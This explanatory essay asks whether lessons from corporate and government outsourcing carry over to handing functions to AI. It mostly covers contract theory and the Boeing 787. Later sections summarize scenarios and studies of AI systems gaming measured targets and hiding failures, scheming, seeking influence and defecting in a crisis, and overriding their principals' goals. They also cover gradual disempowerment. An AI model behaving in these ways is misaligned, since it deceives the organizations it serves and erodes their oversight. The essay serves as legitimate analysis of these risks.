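# Where the outsourcing precedent breaks down when organizations hand functions to AI

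## What outsourcing taught organizations

Outsourcing is paying an outside firm to do work that an organization would otherwise do with its own staff. Companies outsource payroll, customer service and software maintenance. Governments outsource road repair and garbage collection, and some outsource prisons. In 2017, the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, outsourced on average 42% of the cost of the goods and services they provide to the public, according to *Public sector outsourcing*, a research review from IZA World of Labor.

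Organizations that outsource usually hand over a function, meaning a continuing area of work such as payroll, rather than a single task such as correcting one payslip. The vendor is the outside firm that does this work under contract with its own staff. Organizations have handed functions to vendors for decades, and a good deal of it has gone wrong, sometimes expensively. That record is the outsourcing precedent. A delegate is whoever or whatever does the handed-over work, and people now draw on the precedent when they think about a newer kind of delegate, the AI system.

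An organization has handed AI a function once nobody there routinely does the work or looks at every piece of it. An accountant who asks a chatbot to draft a reminder about an unpaid bill is using a tool, because she noticed the bill, reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Her company has handed over a function if an AI system watches all its invoices, sends the reminders, agrees payment plans and records the results, month after month, while staff see only the unusual cases. The same distinction applies to software work. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, distinguishes coding assistants, which respond to single prompts while a developer works, from "agentic" systems, which start from a general description of the goal, plan the job, write the code, run the tests and fix what fails. Even an agentic system is only doing tasks as long as a person starts each job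 and inspects each result.

### Why firms buy some work and keep the rest

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when markets can coordinate work through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, because someone has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check what arrives. Economists call these transaction costs. Work stays inside a firm when organizing it there costs less than buying it.

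Oliver Williamson turned this into predictions about which work firms will outsource. As Klotz summarizes them, the choice depends on how uncertain the work is, how often it recurs and, above all, asset specificity, the degree to which an investment is useful only in one relationship. Suppose a vendor writes payroll software around one client's bonus rules, and the client retrains its staff to use it. The client could choose among ten vendors before signing, but now it faces a switching cost, which is the money, time and quality it would lose by changing supplier. If that comes to $400,000, the vendor can charge nearly $400,000 more than a rival before it makes sense for the client to leave, a problem economists call hold-up. The vendor can also depend on the client, since its specialized software is worth little to anyone else.

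Firms that foresee hold-up invest too little in the relationship or keep the work in-house. Research on IT outsourcing broadly supports this. Klotz cites a 2009 review by Lacity and colleagues of 191 articles, in which asset specificity was among the most consistent predictors of whether firms outsourced. The review also found that firms outsourcing mainly to save money were less satisfied than firms with strategic reasons.

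No one can write a contract detailed enough to remove the danger, because nobody drafting a five-year payroll agreement can foresee every merger, new tax or strike. The agreement is therefore an incomplete contract, one that does not settle what the parties must do in every case that can arise. Oliver Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, asked who gets to decide in the cases the contract does not cover. Their answer, part of the work for which Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, is that whoever owns an asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide about the asset in all of those cases. That right brings bargaining power, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains, and bargaining power affects who is willing to invest.

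The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) formalizes this in a small model. A vendor puts effort *a* into learning a client's work, which costs it *c(a)*. Used with a certain machine, that knowledge produces output worth *b(a)* to the client and a smaller amount, *v(a)*, in its best other use. The two sides cannot contract on the effort or the value, so they bargain over the price later.

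- If the client owns the machine, neither side can produce anything without the other. They split the value and the vendor gets *b(a)*/2.
- If the vendor owns the machine, it could walk away with *v(a)*. It therefore gets *v(a)* plus half of what remains, which comes to (*b(a)* + *v(a)*)/2.

For example, suppose *b(a)* = 8*a*, *v(a)* = 4*a* and *c(a)* = *a*². The joint gain is highest, at 16, when the vendor's effort is 4. If the client owns the machine, the vendor maximizes 4*a* − *a*² and chooses an effort of 2, for a joint gain of 12. If the vendor owns it, the vendor maximizes 6*a* − *a*² and chooses an effort of 3, for a joint gain of 15.

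The example favors vendor ownership because only the vendor invests. Usually the client has to invest as well, and it will hold back if the vendor controls everything. Grossman and Hart's rule gives the asset to the side whose investment matters most, counting only investments that no contract can cover. A client that insists on owning its data and software is safer from hold-up, but its vendor may be less committed as a result.

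Ownership does not determine what a delegate does day to day. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting a delegate (the agent) to serve the interests of whoever engaged it (the principal) when its interests differ and its actions are partly hidden. Both conditions are necessary, because a client would not need to watch a vendor that shared all its aims, and could pay for exactly the conduct it wanted if it could see everything the vendor did. Where both conditions hold, the delegate can collect an agency rent, which is whatever it gains beyond the pay it needs to do the work because it knows or does things the principal cannot see. For example, a vendor that finishes a month's work in 60 hours can bill for 90 if the client cannot tell the difference.

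Paying for results helps, up to a point. Results depend partly on luck, and a delegate who bears that risk will want compensation. Payment by results also pulls effort toward whatever the client can measure. Bengt Holmström, who shared the prize with Hart, showed with Paul Milgrom in 1991 that weak incentives can be better for this reason. In the Academy's example, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores spends too little time on creativity and independent thinking.

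### The Boeing 787

Most of these problems occurred together when Boeing developed the 787 Dreamliner, a long-haul airliner. Boeing used to send its parts subcontractors detailed blueprints. For the 787, it sent looser specifications and left suppliers to draw up their own blueprints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. Some suppliers then passed the engineering on to their own subcontractors. In the Reuters investigation *A wing and a prayer*, Peterson (2011) counted about 50 partners and noted that Boeing had never before let outsiders design and make the wing.

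Money was a large part of why Boeing outsourced work on the 787. Its directors would approve the airplane only if others shared the risk, and in December 2003 suppliers agreed to cover half of an estimated $10 billion development cost, according to HeraldNet's *From the start, Boeing 787 program was rushed*.

Then sections arrived that did not fit together, and some suppliers could not meet their quotas. Because workers assemble an airplane in a fixed sequence, a missing part held up everything after it. Boeing had planned the first delivery for May 2008, but it announced seven delays, and All Nippon Airways received its first 787 in September 2011, almost three and a half years late. KNKX (2011), a public radio station in Washington state, cited estimates of a cost overrun between $12 billion and $18 billion. Another station, KUOW, later put the development cost at more than $25 billion,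 compared with the $5 billion Boeing had once expected. HeraldNet's early estimate is twice that $5 billion, so any claim about how many times its budget the 787 cost depends heavily on the starting figure.

To recover, Boeing took work back. It bought Vought's South Carolina operations, which made part of the rear fuselage, for $580 million by Peterson's account; the Los Angeles Times put the total at about $1 billion in cash and credit. Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, found that Boeing also set up a central support center and moved some of the scattered teams together, largely to see what its partners were doing. Jim Albaugh, then head of Boeing's commercial airplane business, told students in 2011 that the company had given work to firms new to the technology and "didn't provide the oversight that was necessary." He said the recovery had cost far more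 than keeping the key technologies close would have.

The amount of outsourcing cannot by itself explain the 787's troubles. Boeing told Peterson that it had outsourced 65% of the airframe, about the same share as for its earlier 777. The 787 also used new materials, an engine came late and Boeing's own assembly workers struck for 58 days. The better explanation is that Boeing outsourced much of the detailed design along with the manufacturing, and so lost a good part of its ability to notice that something was wrong. Albaugh's diagnosis is consistent with this explanation.

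Quality problems outlasted the delays. *Lessons from Boeing’s 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), from CALCE, an engineering center at the University of Maryland, summarizes a study that links light supervision of suppliers to fuselage gaps and substandard materials. The 787 has still become the bestselling passenger widebody in history, according to Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (2026). Those sales are a reason to hesitate to call the program a failure and to see it as a very expensive way of making a good product.

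### Six lessons

The 787 and the wider record of outsourcing support six pieces of advice.

1. Keep enough expertise to specify the work, check it and replace whoever does it. This is retained expertise, and organizations lose it easily because the people who have it look redundant once the work has gone. Hart-Smith (2001), in *Out-Sourced Profits*, an internal paper by a senior Boeing engineer, pointed out that an outside supplier needs a more complete specification than a company's own factory does, and asked where the skill to write one would come from after in-house production had ended. Ten years later Albaugh conceded that Boeing needed to understand every major system on the airplane better than its suppliers did.

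2. Keep a workable exit. A customer that cannot leave has little to bargain with. Water supply is the plainest case, since a town has one network of pipes and no rival to call. IZA World of Labor reports that where European cities have taken privatized water back into public hands, prices have fallen, as one would expect if the private firms had been using their market power. Investment has fallen too, so some of the saving may not last.

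3. Expect the delegate to serve what you measure and pay for. In the 1990s Britain made its public hospitals compete for contracts. Where competition was stronger, costs and waiting times fell, while the aspects of care that nobody was observing got worse. The data were poor and the reform was short-lived, but a second reform in the 2000s points the same way. This time the government fixed the price of each treatment and let patients choose the hospital, and quality rose in the areas with more competition, at no extra cost. These were public hospitals, so the case is a cousin of outsourcing; the incentives are the same.

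4. Responsibility stays with the organization. Hart-Smith had watched the Douglas Aircraft Company outsource much of its DC-10 airliner and reported that the subcontractors made all the profits while Douglas absorbed all the overruns. Blame follows the same path as money. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, recalls the collapse in 1995 of Barings, a British bank whose trader Nick Leeson controlled both his own trading and the office that recorded it. The inquiry faulted the managers, who had not understood the activity they had delegated or acted on the warnings.

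5. Hand over separable, checkable work first. Garbage collection and road maintenance tend to go well, according to IZA World of Labor, because a city can describe what it wants and see whether it got it. For prisons and job placement the evidence leans toward keeping the work public, though some services that are hard to write contracts for have gone well with vendors, and the review recommends judging those case by case. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had given the theoretical reason in 1997: where a contract cannot pin down quality, a private contractor's incentive to cut costs is typically too strong. Separability matters as much as checking. Hart-Smith found that only single parts and complete moving surfaces, such as flaps, were free of problems with the order of assembly. Whoever made a fuselage panel often had to leave some stiffeners off it, because these had to fit with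 other parts, on the wing for instance, or would have blocked access to them at a later stage.

6. Look for capability loss early, because it shows late. Hart-Smith gave his warning in February 2001, and The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) made it public two years later. Boeing announced the first 787 delay only in 2007. In 2012 its chief executive, Jim McNerney, admitted "We lost control in some cases over quality and service," as IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing at 100* records. One company's history cannot prove a general rule, and the 787 had other troubles, but there is a plausible mechanism. Staff who learned the work in-house stay for years and cover the gap, so the loss goes unnoticed until a new product needs skills that nobody has been practicing. Hart-Smith added that the accounts can mislead in the meantime. Accountants charge the cost of supervising suppliers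 as overhead to whatever work remains in-house, which makes that work look expensive and encourages managers to send it out as well.

### How an AI system differs from a vendor

All six lessons come from delegates that were people, or firms made up of people. An AI system differs from a vendor in five ways that could affect whether the lessons apply. First, a vendor wants profit and its staff want their pay, while researchers disagree about whether an AI system has interests of its own. Second, a customer unhappy with a vendor can often hire a competitor, while a customer unhappy with an AI provider (a company that develops a model and sells access to it) has to look among other developers' models. Third, an AI system can take thousands of actions in the time a vendor's employee needs for one. Fourth, an AI system may work directly in the customer's files and software, even when the model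 runs on the provider's machines. Fifth, people somewhere keep practicing a skill when a vendor takes over the function, but perhaps nobody does when an AI system takes it over.

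## The view that handing work to AI is ordinary delegation

An organization could accept all five differences and still treat an AI system as one more delegate. Vendors also differ from one another in what they want, how fast they work and how easily a client can replace them, and managers have coped by adjusting contracts and how they check the work. On this view, managers can do the same for AI.

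In *From external provision to technological outsourcing*, Dickinson and Yates (2023) apply this view to government, describing AI-supported automation as "technological outsourcing". They draw lessons from research on outsourcing and outline principles for deciding whether to automate a particular process. An agency that thinks of automation as buying software will mostly ask what the software can do. If it thinks of automation as outsourcing, it will also ask whether it can describe the result it wants, whether it would notice a bad one, and how it would take the work back.

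The outsourcing record gives such an agency some guidance. Dickinson and Yates cite *Government outsourcing* (2019), a report by the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The report found that outsourcing waste collection, cleaning, catering and maintenance had brought significant savings and benefits to citizens, but that senior politicians had consistently overstated how much outsourcing saves. According to ITPro's *Public sector IT outsourcing labelled a success despite repeated failures*, the think tank gave personnel and IT work a fairly good "amber/green" rating, despite a string of disasters and little evidence of large savings. An agency that trusted this record would also discount forecasts of savings from AI.

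Dickinson and Yates start from the comparison, however, so their lessons can be no better than it is. They note the lack of solid evidence about what AI-supported automation will do. Their article also dates from 2021, when AI systems could not yet plan and carry out long jobs by themselves, although the journal issue came out two years later.

### A management decision like any other

Spinellis makes the case for organizations in general, with current AI agents in mind. He thinks much of the resistance to them is a moral panic like those over novels, comic books and video games, in which people judge a new technology by its most alarming failures and discount its benefits. He accepts that such fears sometimes have grounds. Early traffic laws absurdly required someone to walk ahead of each car with a red flag, but road crashes now kill about a million people a year. He objects that people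 condemn the technology as a whole when they should ask about particular pieces of work.

Spinellis argues that whether to delegate to an AI agent depends on the task, the controls and who remains accountable, just as it does with an employee or a vendor. The manager should state a clear outcome, give the delegate enough authority and resources, set limits, check progress and plan for what happens if something goes wrong. Managers should keep work if they could not evaluate the results or catch a failure in time. In his example, pilots routinely hand well-defined phases of a flight to the autopilot, but passengers would be appalled if a pilot handed the landing to an untrained flight attendant. The example suggests that being a machine does not by itself disqualify a delegate.

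Most of these rules would be familiar to anyone who has managed a vendor. They favor work that is bounded, observable, reversible and objectively checkable. Spinellis would let AI agents search, summarize, classify, draft and test where a competent person can review the result. He would not give them final responsibility for safety-critical decisions, legal or employment judgments, irreversible payments, or important work whose quality nobody in the organization can assess.

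He also lists more differences than one might expect from someone defending ordinary delegation:

- An AI agent works so fast that a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors.
- It does not normally gain judgment over the years, as an employee does, or grow into a role that the organization will need later.
- Managers have learned to recognize evasion and inexperience in people, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise.
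- Whoever controls the model can silently change its behavior, price or availability.
- An agent is often unlikely to object, or to notice that a formally correct instruction makes no sense for the organization.

Spinellis concludes that these differences "strip AI delegation of many human safeguards". He recommends tighter technical control through tests, access restrictions, review gates, audit trails, spending limits and actions that are easy to reverse.

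He is more cautious than his talk of moral panic suggests. He tells managers not to delegate what they cannot evaluate, and he also says that people are poorly equipped to evaluate AI agents. Together, these claims would rule out much of the work a manager might otherwise hand over. In his account, outsourcing mainly gives managers a set of questions to ask about AI. The answers that worked with vendors may not work with AI, and those answers make up most of what decades of outsourcing taught.

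### Hanson's argument from economics

Economics offers a more general reason to expect that delegating to AI will go much like other delegation. The argument arose in a dispute about AI catastrophe, which began when Paul Christiano (2019) described in *What failure looks like* how people might lose control of society to AI systems without any sudden attack.

Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure over short periods, because developers can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. Much of what people want is harder to measure. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. In his story, a police force hands its work to systems that aim for few complaints and a strong public sense of security, and the systems eventually reach those targets by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People fix the measures for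 a while, until the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to fix. Later writers have developed a similar idea under the name gradual disempowerment.

In the more violent second half of Christiano's story, training may also produce some systems that seek influence. These would behave well as long as doing so brought them trust and resources. They would stop during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

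The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He reads Christiano as predicting agency failure on an enormous scale and finds no support for that in the large economic literature on delegation.

Hanson thinks it plausible that losses from delegation grow roughly in proportion to the activity, though he cites no measurement of this. For example, a company might get $10 million of value from a function and lose $1 million of it because the delegate serves the company's interests imperfectly. If a more capable delegate doubles the value to $20 million, the loss doubles to $2 million, and the company's net gain rises from $9 million to $18 million. A more capable delegate can leave the company worse off only if the loss grows by more than the value.

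His argument from economic models is stronger. Economists usually assume that delegates are perfectly rational, which makes them as clever as anyone can be within the model, and they typically find only modest agency rents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A mine owner cannot see whether a worker digs hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard digging raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, which the owner sets at zero because the worker has nowhere else to go, the worker slacks and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find gets the worker to dig hard, and the owner then expects about $1,433.

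Digging hard raises the worker's chance of the bonus from one in three to two in three. If $100 is the smallest bonus that gets the worker to dig hard, the effort must cost the worker about $33. A worker who digs hard earns about $67 on average, and the $33 left after the cost of the effort is the agency rent. A cleverer worker could not get more, since this one already calculates perfectly.

Hanson lists conditions that make delegation harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, and delegates who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. He does not include intelligence. But several of the conditions he lists could well get worse when a company replaces vendors with AI, so his list is less reassuring than he makes it sound.

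He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a smarter agent, let alone worst with the smartest, and he suspects the opposite. He therefore puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. Even if AI agency problems turn out to be severe, he adds, that would not justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knows the details.

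This last argument has lost most of its force since 2019, because organizations now use AI agents and researchers can watch what they do. S. Phelps and R. Ranson had begun doing so by 2023, and reported in a comment under Hanson's post that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Both models are long out of date, but the test showed that researchers can use experiments as well as theory to settle the question.

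### What the models leave out

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019) by citing real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the protector who became Richard III. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, in present-day Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after a reign of 36 days.

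Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that a few deposed child rulers prove little about the average case. Advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too. If they overthrew adults as often as children, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser made no difference, and Hanson's intuition could still be right. Checking this would require comparing the two rates.

Armstrong's main objection, which does not depend on the count, is that economists mostly study delegates who work where strong institutions punish gross betrayal. The mine worker can slack off but cannot pocket the gold and leave the country. The modest rents in such models therefore depend on institutions or rivals keeping the delegate within bounds. Armstrong doubts that anyone can count on such limits with powerful future AI systems, though he treats that as a separate question that Hanson's argument does not settle. The objection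 has less force for a company that hands its invoices to an AI system today, because courts and auditors can still act against the provider and against people who misuse the system.

In February 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the economic research with help from several economists. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required extremely high agency rents, and he said he did not think so. The AI systems in his scenario collect rents of a normal size. The main loss comes later and outside the delegated task, when the systems use what they have accumulated to gain influence at people's expense. If an employee buys a gun with her earnings and later shoots her employer, the harm is terrible, but economists do not count it as an agency rent. A finding that rents are modest therefore cannot contradict Christiano's scenario.

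They accepted that Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Christiano had not made clear whether people would end up worse off in absolute terms or only have a smaller share of influence. They also cited the researcher Ben Garfinkel's point, which supports Hanson, that people have pursued measurable stand-ins for what they want harder and harder since the industrial revolution, and that life has kept getting better.

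Carlier and Davidson also argued that the models are brittle, meaning that small changes in assumptions can completely change the answer. In the mine example, if the owner can fine the worker $33 for a poor find and pays a $67 bonus for a good one, a good find is still worth $100 more to the worker than a poor one, so the worker still digs hard. But expected pay is now about $33, which only just covers the effort, and the agency rent disappears. The only new assumption is that the worker can pay a fine. Carlier and Davidson ran into this problem themselves when they wrote that delegates inevitably collect some rent, a claim they withdrew after a reader pointed to a standard model in which the delegate collects none.

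The most damaging objection to Hanson concerns the difference in ability between principal and delegate. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the delegate. Models with a perfectly rational delegate usually make the principal perfectly rational too, so they offer little evidence about what happens when the delegate is much cleverer. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the delegate could do. The mine owner, for example, knows that the worker has two options and sets the bonus accordingly. A principal with a far abler delegate may not have thought of the option that matters. When a reader asked Hanson for models with a limited principal and a fully rational delegate, he replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent".

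Hanson replied that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his claim. He had said only that those who expect a radical difference must argue for it, not that economics provides strong evidence against very high rents. He dismissed the complaint about brittle models, since people can say of any theory in any field that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions sensitive to them. He also argued that ordinary business must be full of clients who do not know what their delegates can do. If models that leave this out failed to explain many real problems, economists would have had plenty of reason to write better ones. He concluded that his critics should either show that ignorance about AI differs in kind or scale from the usual sort, or build the models themselves.

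Carlier and Davidson had doubts about building models in which the client does not know about a harmful action the delegate could take. The economists they had consulted thought that such a model would mostly restate its assumptions, because if the delegate gains from the action and the client does not know about it, the delegate takes it and the client suffers. Hanson replied that the model of supply and demand is just as direct and still useful. Carlier and Davidson conceded that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would break with past experience, and that this counts against the most extreme scenarios. They added that if such a gap did open up, the client's ignorance would follow fairly naturally.

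Nobody in this exchange showed that abler delegates take a larger share of the value. The research Hanson relied on could hardly have shown it either, because it rarely makes the delegate abler than the client. His case for a burden of argument therefore rests mainly on experience with human delegates, which is a better guide to some uses of AI than to others. That experience covers an AI system that matches invoices to payments for a company whose accountants could do the same job, but it applies much less well to a system that runs a function nobody at the company can follow. In some outsourcing cases the client did understand less than it needed to, and the 787 is a discouraging example.

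### Applying the theory to AI agents

Several works since 2025 assume that principal-agent theory applies to AI and examine where it needs changing. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies four old problems from the law and economics of agency to AI: the agent knows things the principal does not, it needs some authority, it may not be loyal, and it may pass work on to subagents. According to one of the legal texts it cites, which was written about people, a principal's control is always incomplete because no agent is an automaton that "mindlessly but perfectly executes commands." Conventional software came fairly close to being such an automaton, but AI agents are further from it.

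Rauba and colleagues argue that AI systems can meet both conditions for a principal-agent problem, hidden information and conflicting goals. They think the information condition is easy to meet. An AI agent works from documents and intermediate results that its supervisor never sees, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. Checking every step might take a person longer than doing the job. For conflicting goals, they rely on experiments in which models schemed, meaning that they secretly pursued aims of their own.

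They then match scheming to two standard problems in economics. An AI agent that secretly works against its principal during a job is an example of moral hazard, or hidden action, like the mine worker who slacks. An agent that behaves well only until people trust it with more is an example of adverse selection, or hidden information, like a used-car seller who conceals a fault until the sale. Economists have studied remedies for both, including audits, screening and rewards for disclosure, and Rauba and colleagues want AI researchers to adapt them.

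Hanson used this theory to argue that delegating to AI should turn out tolerably well, while Rauba and colleagues use it to argue that it will go wrong unless somebody designs good rules. A manager who accepts that handing work to AI is ordinary delegation therefore still does not know how well it is likely to go.

They acknowledge that their argument leaves unclear what counts as a contract with an AI system. They suggest treating the model's public release as the point of contracting, so that anything the model conceals before release is adverse selection and anything it conceals afterwards is moral hazard. That boundary may not hold for long. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts that the vocabulary of principal-agent theory "transfers naturally" to AI, but points out that an AI agent's memory and skills may change after delegation. Vendors also change when their staff leave,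 which is why some outsourcing contracts name key people.

A further difficulty is that an agent's pay can affect which AI model it uses. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that receives a share of the value it produces and chooses which model to use and how much computing to spend. The client sees the result but not these choices. Suppose a cheap model costs the agent $5 and produces work worth $100, while a better one costs $25 and produces work worth $160. With a 20% share, the agent makes $15 from the cheap model and $7 from the better one, so it uses the cheap one and the client keeps $80. If its share rises above one third, the agent makes more from the better model. At 40%, for example, it makes $39 from the better model and $35 from the cheap one, so it switches, and the client keeps $96 despite paying a larger share.

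Incentive pay works well if the agent is a firm that sells an AI service, because the firm wants the money and pays for the computing. It is much less clear that it works on the AI system itself. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) observes that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and concludes that incentive pay "has no purchase" on AI agents.

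That would leave a client with two of the usual remedies, monitoring what the agent does and limiting what it can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a trade-off between them, in which an agent that may do more without asking leaves people less to review, but more of its actions can go wrong. If a company lets its AI system approve refunds of up to $500 instead of $50, its staff have much less to check, but the company could lose ten times as much on a bad refund. It would face the same choice if a vendor's call center approved the refunds.

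## Two views that AI is a different kind of delegate

Some writers reject the outsourcing precedent because they think an AI system can be a better delegate than any vendor, and they would tell managers to worry less than the 787 suggests. Others would tell managers to worry more, because they think organizations recovered from bad outsourcing only under conditions that AI removes. Both groups are mostly discussing AI systems more capable than those a company can buy today, so much of what they say is a forecast.

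### The hopeful view

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers and historians, gave the boldest version in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. He thinks people who picture this future ask how clever a single system will be and overlook the consequences of its being digital. He gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog run by two economists, still recommended it.

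The main advantage is that AI workers can be copied. A vendor's best accountant can serve only a few clients, but a company with one excellent AI accountant could run a thousand copies for the price of the computing. Since the cost of training is spread across all the copies, it would be worth training the original far more deeply than any firm trains an employee. Companies could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Patel imagines a central AI running Google, "mega-Sundar" (after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai), which sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. Its copies would replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. In such a company, he writes, "There is no principal-agent problem", because no employee has goals other than the company's.

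*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the economics, supports part of this in more measured terms. It points out that a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents, and that agents keep improving with more data well past the point where a person would stop improving.

Copying also lets a client test the same delegate that will do the work. A company choosing a payroll vendor can read references and run a trial, but the people who did well in the trial may not do the work afterwards. With an AI system, the company can run a test on 3,000 old payslips for which it knows the right answers. If the system makes no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that its error rate on payslips like these is below 0.1%. That result applies to next year's work only if the new payslips resemble the old ones and the provider doesn't change the model. Once the system is in use, the company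 can log every action, restart the system from a known state after a failure, and avoid negotiating with it over pay.

*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) uses an economic model to isolate the advantage of a delegate that needs no incentives. At least three workers carry out a project in sequence, and each one who makes an effort raises its chance of success. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded, so the employer has to offer pay that makes effort worthwhile. Although the model deliberately excludes cost savings, the employer can still have a reason to replace a worker with AI, because AI has no temptation to slack. But the workers also monitor one another, so replacing one may remove someone who would have noticed a colleague slacking.

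Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, explain why companies might come to rely on AI for judgments they now leave to local staff. They build on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. For example, a branch manager may know which customers pay late but always pay. Nobody at headquarters knows this, so it makes sense to let her decide who gets credit. AI can record knowledge that used to exist only in her head and help headquarters process far more of this information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this.

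They are less optimistic than Patel about the result, and warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power and that people may invest less in their own skills. Hart's theory suggests why people would invest less. The branch manager has less to gain from getting to know her customers if the company can copy what she learns and then decide without her.

Patel makes the most important qualification to his claim in a footnote. He writes that the principal-agent problem would vanish among the AI workers but intensify between the AI management, which would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing". A company that hands its payroll to an AI system is in the position of those shareholders. Copies that share an aim will agree with one another even if the company intended a different one. Patel relies on profits and losses to correct this from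 outside. That may work slowly for a whole firm, but it does little for a function such as payroll, whose mistakes barely affect sales.

The hopeful view depends heavily on alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues what the people it serves want. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson describes people as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI, provided it is aligned.

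### The alarmed view

Davidson was responding to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever set out to take it. In this they differ from the second half of Christiano's story, in which some systems seek influence. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
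2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
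6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a hint of what happens when a state needs its people less. These states live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens' taxes.

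The same dependence exists inside a company. A manager who wants to cheat staff out of overtime needs a payroll clerk to enter the wrong hours, and the clerk can refuse, resign or call a labor inspector. If the company outsources payroll, the clerk works for someone else but can still do all three. An AI system may also refuse, but whether it does depends on how its developer trained it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not build power bases of their own, which makes them attractive to a government. In the hopeful view this obedience is an advantage, but it benefits whoever gives the orders.

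Companies and governments can bring about this outcome without wanting it, because each has reason to adopt AI when its rivals do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that this pressure will begin before AI agents work alone, when people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams may win on efficiency even if their work departs from human values. Subramanyam Sahoo goes further in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), arguing that institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. The people bypassed then lose the skill and standing to contest decisions, so bypassing them seems even more reasonable. Eventually they decide little, though they keep their votes and titles.

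Applied to organizations, the argument implies that outsourcing could be reversed for reasons that managers took for granted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. Boeing could take back work on the 787 because people at Vought still knew how to build fuselages. It also had years to act, engineers such as Hart-Smith who were free to object, and suppliers whose staff could talk, complain or leave. A company that hands a function to AI might find that nobody elsewhere does the work by hand, that the delegate raises no objections, and that the change is complete before anyone has judged it. "Gradual" in the theory's name means slower than a sudden AI takeover, which could still be much faster than the decades in which companies learned to outsource.

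### A model of dependence

Mohseni (2026) turns the claim about dependence into a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. People and AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share *x*. AI makes resources more productive for people, so they can live as well as they did before AI on a smaller share, *x*<sub>h</sub>. If AI makes those resources five times as productive, *x*<sub>h</sub> is one fifth.

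The AI also needs something from people. Unless they receive at least a share *x̄*, enough to sustain human labor and institutions, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction *θ* of its full level. An AI with *θ* = 0 depends on people completely, and one with *θ* = 1 does not need them at all. If the AI does not care about people, and conflict costs it nothing, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

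*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*<sub>h</sub>).

Suppose *x*<sub>h</sub> is 20% and *x̄* is 10%. An AI that would be 70% as productive without people can give them up to 30% of the resources and still benefit from their help. That is enough to cover the 20% they need, but whether they get it depends on the bargaining. An AI that would be 90% as productive without them gains nothing from giving them more than 10%, so no deal can keep them as well off as before. If several AI systems competed for human help, the share people receive would rise, but only to the point where the winning system gains nothing from their help.

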